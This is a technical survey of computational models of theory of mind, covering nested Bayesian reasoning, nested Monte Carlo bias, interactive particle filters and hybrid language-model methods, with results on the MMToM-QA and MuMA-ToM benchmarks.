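In the standard example, Zoe wants to meet Ali after work but does not know which bar he will choose. Suppose there are two, the Tavern and the Anchor, and that after allowing for quality and distance they are worth 2 and 1 to Ali. Meeting him is worth 10 to Zoe. A slightly simplified memo program has two statements:

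```
Zoe: thinks[Ali: chooses(bar in Bars, wpp=exp(value(bar)))]
Zoe: chooses(bar in Bars, wpp=exp(10 * Pr[bar == Ali.bar]))
```

Here "wpp" means "with probability proportional to", so both agents make softmax choices with β = 1. The first statement describes Ali as Zoe imagines him, who goes to the Tavern with probability 0.73. The Tavern is therefore worth 7.3 to Zoe and the Anchor 2.7, so she goes to the Tavern 99% of the time and meets Ali 73% of the time.

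Suppose the programmer forgets that Zoe has to average over her uncertainty, and makes her choice depend directly on whether her bar is Ali's bar. memo rejects this program, because Zoe cannot base a choice on something she does not know. WebPPL, a general probabilistic language based on JavaScript, runs the equivalent program. It draws a bar for Ali and weights it by how much he likes it, then draws a bar for Zoe and multiplies the weight by exp(10) if the two match. They meet 99.995% of the time, because Zoe's choice depends on the bar Ali actually chose, which she should not know.

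The mistake comes from applying Zoe's preference to the whole run, including Ali's part of it. Suppose the Anchor also serves Zoe's favourite food, which makes it worth 3 more to her. The faulty program sends Ali to the Anchor 88% of the time, although his preferences haven't changed and he knows nothing about Zoe. In the correct program he still goes there 27% of the time. Chandra and colleagues say in their later paper on theories of mind as programming languages that even experienced programmers often make this kind of mistake.

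A WebPPL programmer can avoid this problem by putting Ali's choice in a separate inner inference and calculating Zoe's expected utility from the result. Any memo program can be translated into a general-purpose language. Chandra and colleagues argue that memo is a model of an adult's theory of mind because of what it rules out, and that a restricted version, unable to represent false beliefs, could model a three-year-old's. Memo's restrictions also catch errors that would otherwise look like findings.

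The example also shows where a single Bayesian network fails. Suppose the bars are equally good, and Zoe thinks Ali is equally likely to work at City Hall, near the Tavern, or at the hospital, near the Anchor. If he chooses the nearer bar 88% of the time and she meets him at the Tavern, she should be 88% sure that he works at City Hall. The next day, she should expect him at the Tavern with probability 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 0.79. To predict where Zoe will go on the second day, the program has to carry out her inference about Ali's job as a step in her decision.

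### Enumeration and caching

With two bars, a program can list every combination of choices, multiply the probabilities within each one and add the results. This method, called enumeration, gives exact answers. The computation grows quickly with the depth of nesting because each agent's calculation contains the other's, but much of that work is repeated.

In the rational speech act model, for example, a pragmatic listener who hears "glasses" simulates a speaker for each of two faces, and each speaker simulates a literal listener for each of two words. That takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 inferences. A second round of reasoning raises the total to 31, and a third to 127. Because there are only two words and two faces, a program that stores and reuses each answer needs only 5, 9 and 13 inferences for one, two and three rounds.

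Storing answers like this is called caching. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (2012) presents an algorithm that does it automatically. Stuhlmüller reports that merging and reusing these shared calculations can make models of reasoning about reasoning tractable.

memo gets its speed from array programming, which applies one operation to a whole table of numbers at once, something graphics processors do well. The language's page on PyPI, the main repository for Python software, reports speedups of 3,000 times or more over earlier models and a POMDP solver in 15 lines of code.

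Caching helps only if the same question comes up more than once. In a long interaction, the other agent's belief depends on everything it has seen, and two histories rarely lead to exactly the same belief. If the possibilities are also continuous, a program cannot list them and usually samples them instead.

### Why sampling inside sampling is biased

To estimate an average by sampling, a program draws N random cases and takes their mean. The estimate is noisy but unbiased, meaning it is right on average. This stops being true when one sampled estimate is used to calculate another.

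Suppose Zoe cannot calculate Ali's probabilities and instead imagines his evening a few times before each decision. If she imagines it only once, she places him at the Tavern with probability 0.73 and at the Anchor otherwise, and she almost always goes where she imagined him. Over many decisions, she goes to the Tavern 73% of the time, when the correct figure is 99%.

| Times Zoe imagines Ali's evening | Average probability that she goes to the Tavern |
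|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.986 |
| Exact calculation | 0.990 |

Simulating more of Zoe's decisions only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Each imagined evening is an unbiased guess about Ali, but softmax is a curved function, so averaging its outputs generally gives a different result from applying it to the average input. According to *On the Pitfalls of Nested Monte Carlo* (2016), the number of inner samples, here the imagined evenings, generally has to grow without limit too for the estimate to converge to the correct value.

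Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2018), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, worked out how fast the error shrinks. Let T be the total number of samples and D the number of inferences nested inside the outermost one. If the functions involved are smooth, and the program divides its samples between the layers in the best way, the mean squared error falls in proportion to

1 / T^(2/(D+2))

For one nested layer, the best division makes the number of outer samples proportional to the square of the number of inner samples. If the functions have sharp corners, or the program increases the number of samples in all layers at the same rate, the guaranteed convergence rate is only 1 / T^(1/(D+1)). With D = 0, both formulas give the usual 1/T.

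These exponents look harmless until one works out how many more samples are needed to make the typical error ten times smaller:

| Nested layers | Smooth functions, best division | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 times as many | 100 times as many |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |

The rates are upper bounds on the error, so the error may fall faster on particular problems. *On the Pitfalls of Nested Monte Carlo* tested a model with one nested layer and a known answer, and the error fell at about the theoretical rate.

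There are two exceptions. The bias disappears if the outer calculation is linear in the inner estimate. If Zoe has decided on the Tavern, for example, her chance of meeting Ali is just his probability of being there, and one imagined evening per run is enough. And if the outer quantity has only a few possible values, a program can make a separate estimate for each and cache it, which restores the ordinary 1/T rate.

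Rainforth found that existing probabilistic languages mostly kept the number of inner samples fixed, so their answers to nested problems did not converge to the right ones however long they ran. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018) makes the same criticism. To fix the problem, Rainforth proposed an estimator that gradually increases the number of inner samples without redoing earlier ones.

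### The interactive particle filter

An agent in an I-POMDP faces this problem at every step, because it has to update a belief about someone else's belief. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009) developed the first generally applicable approximation.

It extends the particle filter, which represents a belief by a collection of guesses called particles. If 85 particles out of 100 have the tiger on the left, the agent's probability for the left is 0.85. In the interactive version, each particle contains a physical state and a model of the other agent, whose belief may itself be a collection of particles. When Alice acts and observes something, the filter does the following:

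1. **Propagation.** For each particle, it solves Bob's planning problem to find what he would do, picks one of his best actions at random, and samples the next physical state.
2. **Updating Bob's belief.** It works out what Bob would believe after each observation he might have made, so each particle splits into several. If Bob is at level 0, this is an ordinary POMDP update. If he is at a higher level, the filter runs a copy of itself from his point of view, one level down.
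3. **Weighting.** It multiplies the probability of Bob's supposed observation by the probability of what Alice actually observed.
4. **Resampling.** It draws a new collection of the original size, choosing particles in proportion to their weights.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz illustrate this with two particles for the two-agent tiger game. The tiger is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and in both Bob assigns probability 0.5 to the left. Bob listens, and since he may hear a growl from either side, the two particles become four. Alice hears a growl from the left and no creak. The particle in which the tiger is on the left and Bob thinks the left more likely gets a weight of 0.85 × 0.765 = 0.65. Here 0.85 is the chance that Bob hears the growl from the correct side, and 0.765 (0.85 × 0.9) is the chance that Alice does and also hears no creak. After rescaling, the four weights are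 0.7225, 0.1275, 0.0225 and 0.1275, which match the full calculation exactly.

If the filter resamples by drawing two particles independently, there is a 72% chance that both will have the tiger on the left. Alice would then be certain that the tiger is there, and no later growl could change her mind until someone opened a door. With thousands of particles, it is very unlikely that all of them will have the tiger on the left.

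Running times for a single belief update in the tiger game, measured on a desktop computer of the time, show the effect of adding a level. The comparison method evaluates the belief at every point on a regular grid.

| | 500 particles or grid points | 1,000 particles or grid points |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, particle filter | 0.15 seconds | 0.33 seconds |
| Level 1, grid | 22 seconds | 85 seconds |
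| Level 2, particle filter | 2.4 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Level 2, grid | 35 minutes | 77 minutes |

The filter is much faster than the grid at both levels, but with 500 particles, going from level 1 to level 2 makes it almost a thousand times slower. With N particles at each level and K other agents, it has to solve up to about (KN)ˡ models at level l, so the amount of computation still grows exponentially with the level. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz suggest using fewer particles for more deeply nested beliefs, which are less likely to affect the best action.

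The resulting plans were good. For a level-1 agent planning two moves ahead, the worst plan found with 100 particles was worth 5.6 less than the best possible one, and with 1,000 particles there was no loss. For three moves, the losses were 4.4 and 2.8. The guaranteed limits on the loss were much looser, between 42 and 121, but still tighter than the 209 and 298 that hold for any plan. At level 2 and above, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz could not find a useful guarantee, because a slight error in estimating Bob's belief may change his predicted action from listening to opening a door, making Alice's prediction completely wrong.

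The filter does not reduce the number of possible futures. Alice has three actions and six possible observations, so she could have 18 different beliefs after one step, 324 after two, and more than 100,000 after four. Considering only a random sample of the observations cut the time to compute a four-move plan from 19 minutes to 3 and made seven-move plans possible. Sampling saved little time in a problem with only three possible observations per step.

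### Grouping models that predict the same behaviour

Alice may not need to track Bob's exact belief. When he has one move left, his choice depends only on whether his probability for "left" is below 0.1, above 0.9 or in between, so his infinitely many possible beliefs fall into three groups. Alice can replace a distribution over his beliefs with three probabilities, one for each group, without changing her predictions.

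Models that lead to the same behaviour are behaviourally equivalent. When Bob has more than one move left, two beliefs are equivalent only if he would do the same thing now and after anything he might hear. Suppose he has two moves left and the tiger stays put. He listens whether his probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.5 or 0.65. A growl from the left would raise 0.5 to 0.85 and 0.65 to 0.91, and he would then open a door only in the second case. The groups of equivalent beliefs therefore become smaller and more numerous as the horizon grows. The number of groups stays finite because Bob has finitely many plans. An exact POMDP solver finds the groups as a by-product, since it records which plan is best for which beliefs.

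Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz used this idea in 2006 to solve small I-POMDPs exactly. In *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023), Jha, Le and colleagues count it among the methods that work reliably but do not scale to complex environments. Grouping also loses information that Alice would need to correct a mistaken belief of Bob's that has not yet affected his actions, though it keeps everything she needs to predict him.

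### Planners that stop early

All these methods repeatedly solve another agent's planning problem, and usually assume that the agent solves it perfectly. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that an observer would then have to work out the best plan for every possible goal in advance. They instead assume that the agent plans a little, acts, and plans again.

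Their model agent first draws a random search budget, the number of states it will examine before it stops. It then searches forward from where it is, favouring states that look cheap:

P(examining state s next) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ)

Here f(s) is the cost of getting to s plus a rough estimate of the cost from there to the goal, and γ controls how random the search is. With γ = 1, the agent chooses a state with f = 10 over one with f = 12 about 88% of the time. When the budget runs out, the agent follows its plan to the last state it selected. It plans again if it reaches the end of that plan or meets something unexpected.

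The observer's algorithm, sequential inverse plan search, is a particle filter in which every particle holds a possible goal and a partial plan. When the agent moves, the algorithm extends a particle's plan only if the plan has run out or no longer fits the situation, so most steps require little new planning. It then reweights the particles by how well they predict what the observer saw. If a few particles have nearly all the weight, it resamples the particles and tries changes to them. It may propose a goal close to the agent's current position, which can bring back a goal that the filter discarded too early, or it may go back to the moment when a hypothetical plan stopped matching the agent's path and plan again from there.

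This approach can also infer the goal of an agent that fails. In one scene, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its only key on the first door, which brings it closer to the gem, without noticing that it needed to collect two other keys first. The agent can no longer succeed, so Ramírez and Geffner's formula has no successful plans whose costs it could compare. A planner that stops early could easily have made this mistake, so the algorithm still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem. Across a range of such problems, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report better accuracy than a standard method based on optimal policies, often with orders of magnitude less computation.

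The algorithm still needs a list of goals to consider. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) generates these goals from what the agent has done so far. If someone spelling a word with blocks puts "i" on top of "n", the program proposes "pink" and then tests it by inverse planning.

### Learned guesses

A neural network can learn to make such proposals or replace the explicit inference altogether. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) took the second approach in *Machine Theory of Mind*. Their network, ToMnet, was trained on the behavior of many simulated agents moving around small grids, and it learned to predict what new agents would do. It had no built-in model of planning or belief, yet it passed a version of the Sally and Anne test.

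Jha and colleagues combined a network with an explicit model. In their main test, Alice wants to put two particular blocks next to each other in a grid that contains ten. Bob either helps or hinders her, but has to infer her goal from her movements. An observer watching them has to infer whether Bob is helping or hindering. There are 45 possible pairs of blocks and two possible intentions for Bob, which makes 90 hypotheses.

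The network proposes goals that Bob might think Alice has, and the explicit model checks each one by working out what Bob would do if he believed it. The calculation divides each goal's weight by the probability that the network would propose it, so a goal isn't rated more probable just because the network proposes it often. Jha and colleagues train the networks from the lowest level up, using each level's network to generate training examples for the next.

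This method checked only 6 of the 90 hypotheses and was about as accurate as checking them all. Random proposals did much worse, and so did ToMnet when Jha and colleagues trained it for this task. The proposing network was right about Alice's goal only around 17% of the time. That can be enough, because five independent proposals at that rate will include the true goal 61% of the time, compared with 11% for random guesses.

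The approach moves much of the computation into training, but evaluating each proposal still requires planning, and the number of calculations still multiplies with every level of nesting. A network may also give poor proposals in situations unlike its training examples, and checking those proposals cannot recover a hypothesis the network never generated. Some later systems use language models to generate proposals because their training data covers a far wider range of situations.

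### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Complexity theory describes how fast the work of solving a problem must grow with the problem's size, whatever the method. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz cite a proof that finding the best joint plan for a decentralised POMDP is NEXP-complete. Problems in this class can provably require exponential time, without assuming any unproved conjecture.

Just keeping track of beliefs is hard too. In dynamic epistemic logic, each event that somebody may have missed can double the number of worlds in the model, so 20 such events can produce about a million worlds. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* proves that answering questions about beliefs in these models is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. A 2018 follow-up by Iris van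 de Pol, Iris van Rooij and Jakub Szymanik showed that the problem stays hard when the order of the beliefs is limited, so even a question about only what Sally thinks is hard to answer after a long series of ambiguous events.

These results rule out an efficient method that works for every problem of a given kind, but the problems people usually meet may still be easy. With 20 muddy children, the model starts with about a million worlds, but no child needs to consider them. A child who sees k muddy foreheads waits for k rounds of "no" and then says "yes". The puzzle has a regularity that makes most of the worlds irrelevant, and many everyday situations probably do too.

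Even ordinary cases can take a long time to compute. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz also tried their methods on a drone searching a grid of nine squares for a person who may be trying to avoid it. A plan four steps long took two hours. Computers are much faster now, but each added level or step multiplies the work. If each further level takes a thousand times as long, as it did in the tiger game, a computer 3,000 times faster can handle only one more level in the same time. If each further step multiplies the number of beliefs by 18, it can handle fewer than three more steps. Most of the progress has come from calculating less, by merging, grouping or guessing well.

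### Could people be doing this?

People seem to reason about each other quickly and without much effort, which suggests an objection to nested Bayesian models of human thought:

1. People can carry out only calculations that a brain can finish in the time available.
2. Exact inference about nested beliefs is intractable in general.
3. People make such inferences in seconds.
4. So people are not doing exact inference about nested beliefs.

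One common reply is that the models describe which conclusions people reach, not how they reach them, as Baker and colleagues say of BToM. This is only a partial answer, because if no method could produce the right conclusions in reasonable time, people are not reaching them. Van Rooij has argued for this reason that theories of what the mind computes should be limited to functions that a mind with realistic resources could compute.

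A better reply is that step 2 is about the general problem, which people may never solve. The food-truck scenes involve one agent, a few trucks and two parking spots, so a small computer can do the calculation exactly. In strategic games, people mostly reason through one or two levels. But if this reply is right, a close match between people and an exact model in a scene with three trucks is not evidence that people calculate the same way at a party with thirty guests.

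People may also use approximations like those in the algorithms above. They might consider only a few hypotheses that come to mind quickly, as in Jha and colleagues' method, or assume that others plan only a few steps at a time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite evidence that even 18-month-old infants help adults whose plans have failed, so people can apparently recognise a goal without seeing a good plan.

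The claim that people approximate is too vague to test until someone says which approximation they use, because different approximations lead to different mistakes. If Zoe imagines Ali's evening only once before deciding, she will go to the Tavern 73% of the time. A researcher who assumed that she calculates exactly would explain the same behaviour with a β of 0.22 instead of 1, and conclude that she is careless or doesn't much care about meeting Ali. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher could give her more time. If she is approximating, she can imagine more evenings, which should bring her closer to 99%. If she only weakly wants to see Ali, the extra time should make no difference.

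Ying and colleagues included a penalty in their model for watching another character, but none for working out what that character wants. Before running the model, they calculated and stored the inferences for every path a participant might see. The model therefore describes the choices of someone who already has these inferences, whereas the participants had no stored results to look up. It does not explain how people make such inferences so easily.

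## Bayesian models with language models as components

Before running the food-truck experiments, Baker and colleagues had to decide which trucks the student might want, what he might believe about the far parking spot, and how much he minded walking. Somebody has to make such decisions for all the hand-built models described so far. Even a memo program cannot be used to reason about a bar that the programmer left out. Listing the possibilities is manageable with three trucks, but nobody can list everything a person in a kitchen might be looking for.

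A language model can suggest plausible goals from a plain description of the kitchen, but it may then weigh the evidence badly. Hybrid methods therefore use an explicit Bayesian procedure to combine what the language model supplies. Depending on the method, the language model may supply a translation, a probability, a list of hypotheses or the structure of the Bayesian model itself.

### Two household benchmarks

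Researchers mostly compare these methods on two sets of questions about people in a simulated home. MMToM-QA has 600 questions about 134 videos with accompanying text. In each video, one person searches for an object. Half the questions are about the person's beliefs and half are about their goal, and each has two possible answers. In one video, Mark opens and closes the stove and four kitchen cabinets, and is about to open the microwave. The question is whether he thinks there is a salmon in the microwave, if a salmon is what he wants. He probably does, because otherwise he would have no reason to open it.

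MuMA-ToM has 900 questions about 225 episodes in which people also talk to each other. A third of the questions concern a person's belief about an object, a third concern social goals such as helping or hindering, and a third concern one person's belief about another's goal. In an example from *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in the bedroom cabinet, and he finds nothing there. Jessica was trying to help if she believed the magazine was in the cabinet, but she was probably misleading him if she believed it was on the table.

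People answer about 93% of the questions correctly on each benchmark. GPT-4o, the 2024 OpenAI model that most of these studies use, scores 64% on MuMA-ToM and 44% on MMToM-QA when it answers directly. On MMToM-QA's goal questions it scores 32%, which is worse than guessing.

A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scores 1.3% on one type of goal question. Always choosing the opposite of its answer would score 98.7%, so the model must be responding to some difference between the two answers and using it to pick the wrong one. A method could therefore score much higher on these questions by correcting a single consistent mistake.

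### Translating sentences about beliefs

*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) presents LaBToM, which uses a language model only for translation. Participants watched a player in a maze search boxes for the keys needed to reach one of four gems. Some participants wrote sentences about the player's beliefs, and others rated how likely those sentences were to be true.

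To predict the ratings, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, translates each sentence into a formula in probabilistic epistemic logic. "The player thinks the key might be in box 1" is true if the player gives box 1 a probability of at least 0.2. The threshold is 0.75 for "believes" and 0.95 for "must". "Knows" also requires the belief to be true. Separately, a version of BToM infers the player's goal and beliefs from the player's path.

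Each belief the player could hold divides probability among the possible states in thirds. If a key is in one of three boxes, there are ten such beliefs. "The player believes the key is in box 1" is true of one of them, and "The player thinks the key might be in box 1" is true of six.

Suppose the player goes to box 1 first, and the ten beliefs were equally likely beforehand. A player with all three portions on box 1 would do this with probability 0.9, a player with two portions there with probability 0.8, with one portion 0.3, and with none 0.05. LaBToM compares how well each sentence and its opposite predict the move:

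- **"Believes":** the move has a probability of 0.9 if the sentence is true and 0.3 on average if it is false, so the score is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.
- **"Might":** the averages are 0.57 and 0.05, so the score is 0.92.

The actual probability that the player believes the key is in box 1 is only 0.25, because the starting probability was 0.1. LaBToM uses the higher score on the assumption that people rate a sentence as if it had been equally likely to be true or false at the start.

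With only three portions, the player's probability for a statement can never fall between 2/3 and 1, so the thresholds of 0.75 and 0.95 always give the same result. The model therefore cannot distinguish between believing the key is in box 1 and being certain of it.

LaBToM's scores nevertheless had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. GPT-4o reached 0.52 at best, even when given a written account of the player's moves and some human ratings as examples. Ying and colleagues fitted LaBToM's thresholds and β to the same ratings, which gives it an advantage, but they report that it still led with parameters chosen to make it do badly. LaBToM's performance also depended on its theory of mind, since a version in which the player already knew where the keys were had a correlation of only 0.10.

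Llama's translations had the right meaning 91% of the time when the formal language included terms such as "believes" and "might", but only 42% of the time when Llama had to write out the comparisons of probabilities. In one mistake, "The player believes that box 3 is empty" became a formula that also required box 3 to be empty. Under that translation nobody can have a false belief about the box, and correct inference about the player does not fix this error. When every sentence is translated correctly, LaBToM's correlation rises from 0.76 to 0.81.

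LIRAS, a related system, translates the description of a whole scene, not just single sentences, into a model of that particular situation. A planner then uses the model to infer mental states.

### Estimating how likely an action is

LaBToM can calculate how likely each move is because the maze has simple rules. For less orderly settings, BIP-ALM, introduced with MMToM-QA in 2024, uses a language model to estimate these likelihoods. For Mark, the model would estimate how likely he is to open the microwave if he wants a salmon and thinks one is inside, and how likely if he thinks there isn't one. BIP-ALM then combines the estimates using Bayes' rule. LIMP, introduced with MuMA-ToM, describes mental states in ordinary language and also covers what one person thinks another wants. A scalable Bayesian planner from 2025 addresses the amount of computation that long sequences of actions require.

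In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out that BIP-ALM and LIMP both assume that every goal is to find an object and every belief is about where it is. Neither method transfers well. With GPT-4o, LIMP scores 76.6% on MuMA-ToM but 55.3% on MMToM-QA. Zhang and colleagues report a score of 76.7% for BIP-ALM on MMToM-QA, while Liao and colleagues, using GPT-4o, report 56.2%. The original BIP-ALM used a language model with extra training for the task, which may explain the difference.

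A robot can use the same kind of estimate. In Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, a person and a robot build a structure from nine pieces, and each knows only what it should look like from their own side. For every design the person might have in mind, a language model predicts what the person would do and compares this with what they did. The result replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule. A softmax model of the person could have required solving a separate planning problem for every design. The person and robot finished in fewer steps with this inference than without it, but only five people took part.

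### Proposing the hypotheses

In LAIP, the language model also generates the candidate explanations. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) tests LAIP on a variant of the food-truck task. A person walks far enough to see that a Japanese restaurant is closed, then turns back and eats at a Chinese one, although a Mexican one is also open. The best explanation is that they like Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican.

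GPT-4o proposed 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes, each with the same starting probability. For each hypothesis, it estimated the probability of every move the person could make. A program then rescaled these estimates to add up to 1 and applied Bayes' rule. LAIP gave the best explanation a probability of 48%, while GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when it received the same hypotheses and estimated their probabilities directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, LAIP gave the same explanation only 0.3%.

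LAIP can also propose possible actions. In another test, Carol tries to learn what food Alice likes from four of her meals. At three of them, Alice eats something other than her favourites because she is ill or has little choice. LAIP gave two of her favourites, Thai and Indian food, a combined probability of 0.37, while the direct method gave them 0.05 and mostly inferred that she liked plain food.

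On MMToM-QA's goal questions, LAIP raised the score of GPT-4, an older model, from 34% to 67.5%. Most of the gain came from questions about people who had just updated their beliefs, where the score rose from 2.7% to 80.4%. When the person had a false belief, the score with LAIP was 46.6%, below chance.

ThoughtTracing works like a particle filter whose particles are written hypotheses about what a person in a story is thinking. It reweights these hypotheses after each thing the person sees or does. With GPT-4o, it scores 58.1% on the text version of MMToM-QA.

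### Choosing the variables

LAIP still assumes that preferences are what needs explaining. Zhang and colleagues designed AutoToM to work out for itself which mental states matter and how much of the story to consider:

1. A language model puts the story's states, actions and remarks on a timeline and identifies what the question asks about.
2. Starting with only the last time step, it proposes the smallest set of mental variables that could answer the question.
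3. It suggests a few values for each variable, and the program discards the unlikely ones.
4. It estimates the probabilities that link the variables, such as the probability of an action given a belief and a goal. The program combines them into a probability for each answer.
5. If the result is too uncertain, the program tries adding a goal, a belief, an observation or a model of another agent, and keeps whichever addition improves the model most.
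6. If the result is still too uncertain and no addition helps, the program includes the previous time step and tries again.

"Improves" here means raising the utility of the model M for the question q:

U(M, q) = −H − 0.02 × (number of mental variables)

H is the entropy of the answer, −Σ p ln p, which is zero if one answer is certain and highest if all are equally likely. The program stops when U reaches −0.693.

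In one story, Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop, and a monkey then damages them without her noticing. She starts arranging a bouquet, and the program is asked whether she believes the roses are fresh. The initial model has two mental variables, her observation and her belief, and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Its utility is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, just below the threshold. The program then takes her action into account and adds her goal, a beautiful bouquet. She is unlikely to use roses she knows are damaged, so the probability that she thinks they are fresh rises to 0.97. The utility is now −0.135 − 0.06 = −0.195, which is above the threshold, so the program answers.

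The threshold is low. With three variables and two possible answers, the program stops once it assigns one answer about twice the probability of the other.

A more serious problem is that the utility measures confidence, not accuracy. In the earlier example, an observer sees someone take the apples instead of walking to the box, and correctly infers from this evidence a probability of 0.38 that the person expected an orange. The entropy of that answer is 0.664, so with two variables its utility is −0.704. AutoToM would reject it and look for a model that gave a more confident answer.

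AutoToM also simplifies nested beliefs. To work out what Alice thinks Bob thinks, it samples one state from Alice's belief and reasons from that state. This does little harm if Alice is nearly certain, but otherwise it introduces the same bias as in Zoe's decisions when she imagines Ali's evening only once.

With GPT-4o, the first version of AutoToM scored 75.5% on MMToM-QA and 81.4% on MuMA-ToM. A later version reached 83% on MMToM-QA. Choosing the variables automatically helps mainly when the questions vary in kind. Always using a POMDP raised the first version's score on MMToM-QA to 79.8% but lowered its score to 50.8% on MuMA-ToM, where many questions concern what one person thinks about another. Across five benchmarks, AutoToM averaged 80.9%, compared with 82.7% when researchers specified the models by hand.

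### Training on a planner's estimates

MindZero (Liao et al., 2026) uses a planner to train the language model. The planner estimates how likely an agent's actions would be under the mental states the model infers, and these estimates serve as the model's reward. The training examples don't need labels for the agents' real beliefs and goals. After training, the model infers mental states in a single pass, without calculating these likelihoods explicitly.

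This kind of reward is most informative when only one explanation fits, as when the person in the fruit example walks to the box. If the person takes the apples instead, that action is 92%, 98.5% or 99.7% likely, depending on which of three explanations is true. A reward based only on these figures would always favour the third explanation, although the three are almost equally probable. To avoid this, the training would have to reward the model for spreading its probability over all three.

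### Recording who saw what

PIP-ToM, which Liao and colleagues introduced in 2026, keeps a separate record for each character of what they saw, did and heard. The record also includes the source of each piece of information. If Mary says the carrot is in the fridge, the program stores this as a remark by Mary, not as a fact about the carrot.

The rest of the method resembles AutoToM, except that the program adjusts the language model's scores before combining them:

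adjusted score = min(1, original score × factor)

The factor is above 1 if the relevant evidence supports a hypothesis, below 1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 1 otherwise. Suppose two possible beliefs are equally likely before scoring and have scores of 0.6 and 0.5. If the evidence contradicts the first belief and the factor is 0.5, that belief's score falls to 0.3 and its probability falls from 0.55 to 0.375. Liao and colleagues call these adjustments heuristic and do not treat the results as calibrated probabilities.

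With GPT-4o, PIP-ToM scores 92.56% on MuMA-ToM and 95.00% on MMToM-QA, about as high as people do. Wizwand's *theory of mind reasoning* leaderboard lists higher scores on both for a method called UserHarness, at 95.89% and 98.5%.

Liao and colleagues also ran a more controlled test with 50 stories in which a character sees an object in one place, and the object then moves to one of two other places, either in or out of the character's view. When the character missed the move, PIP-ToM was right about the character's belief 99% of the time. Without the separate records, it was right 22% of the time, and in all 78 mistakes it gave the object's real location, which is the same mistake as saying that Sally will look in the box.

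On all the belief questions in this test, AutoToM scored 57.5% and GPT-4o by itself 57%. AutoToM's Bayesian calculation barely helped, because AutoToM relies on the language model to work out what each character saw. PIP-ToM instead uses tags in the input that indicate what each character could see or hear. Extracting those tags from real video is a separate problem, and Liao and colleagues have not tested how well their method works when the tags contain errors.

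### What the Bayesian part contributes

The records in PIP-ToM play a similar role to the arrows in Bolander's models and do not require probabilities. This raises the question of how much of these methods' success comes from Bayesian inference.

To test the arithmetic separately, Gelpí and colleagues gave the language model all the prior probabilities and likelihoods and had it, rather than the program, apply Bayes' rule. This made almost no difference with GPT-4o, but two weaker models, Mixtral and Gemma 2, did much worse. GPT-4o did need the problem broken into the steps that Bayes' rule requires. When it judged the hypotheses directly, without first estimating how likely each one made the person's actions, its answers did not correlate significantly with those of an exact Bayesian model.

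Liao and colleagues compared PIP-ToM with a version that skips the Bayesian model whenever matching the recorded evidence to the possible answers already produces a ranking. On those questions, the accuracy with GPT-4o was:

| Type of question | Number of questions | Matching alone | With the Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in MMToM-QA | 290 | 100% | 100% |
| Beliefs in MuMA-ToM | 199 | 100% | 97% |
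| Goals in MMToM-QA | 185 | 66% | 88% |
| Beliefs about another person's goal in MuMA-ToM | 300 | 76% | 97% |

When a character's record already establishes what the character believes, the program doesn't need to infer the belief. To identify a goal, the program also has to explain why the character acted as they did, and the Bayesian model helps a great deal with this.

PDDL-Mind answers such questions without Bayesian inference. It uses a language model to turn a story into states and actions in a formal planning language, and checks every change against a set of rules. Liao and colleagues classify it as a state-tracking method, separate from methods that infer mental states with a Bayesian model. With GPT-4o, it scores 88% on both benchmarks, higher than AutoToM. It also gets 85.7% of MMToM-QA's goal questions right, against 69.3% for AutoToM. A reliable account of what happened therefore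 seems to matter at least as much as Bayesian inference.

### Scores that are not likelihoods

Bayes' rule uses the probability of an action given a hypothesis. For each hypothesis, the probabilities of all the actions the person could have taken must add up to 1, but a language model's judgements of how plausible those actions are do not have to.

Suppose Mark opens the fridge. If he wants a salmon and thinks it is in the fridge, he would do this with probability 0.9. If he has no idea where the salmon is and picks one of five containers at random, the probability is 0.2. With equal priors, the first explanation should get a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82. But opening the fridge is reasonable in either case, and if a language model rates it 0.9 both times, the two explanations stay at 50% each.

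PIP-ToM and the model it builds on use the probability that the language model gives to one of two responses. These probabilities need not add up to 1 over the possible actions. LAIP avoids this problem by estimating the probabilities of all the possible actions together and rescaling them, provided its list of actions is complete. In the restaurant task, where the list is short, GPT-4o's results had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the exact model. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM's estimates can also be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

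Small errors could build up over a long story. The fused account of Mark's search has 23 time steps. If the estimates favoured the wrong belief by a factor of 1.2 at each step, the final odds would be wrong by a factor of about 66. The evidence for this is mixed. When AutoToM had to use every time step, its average score over the five benchmarks fell from 80.9% to 78%, but its score rose by a point on MMToM-QA, which has especially long stories.

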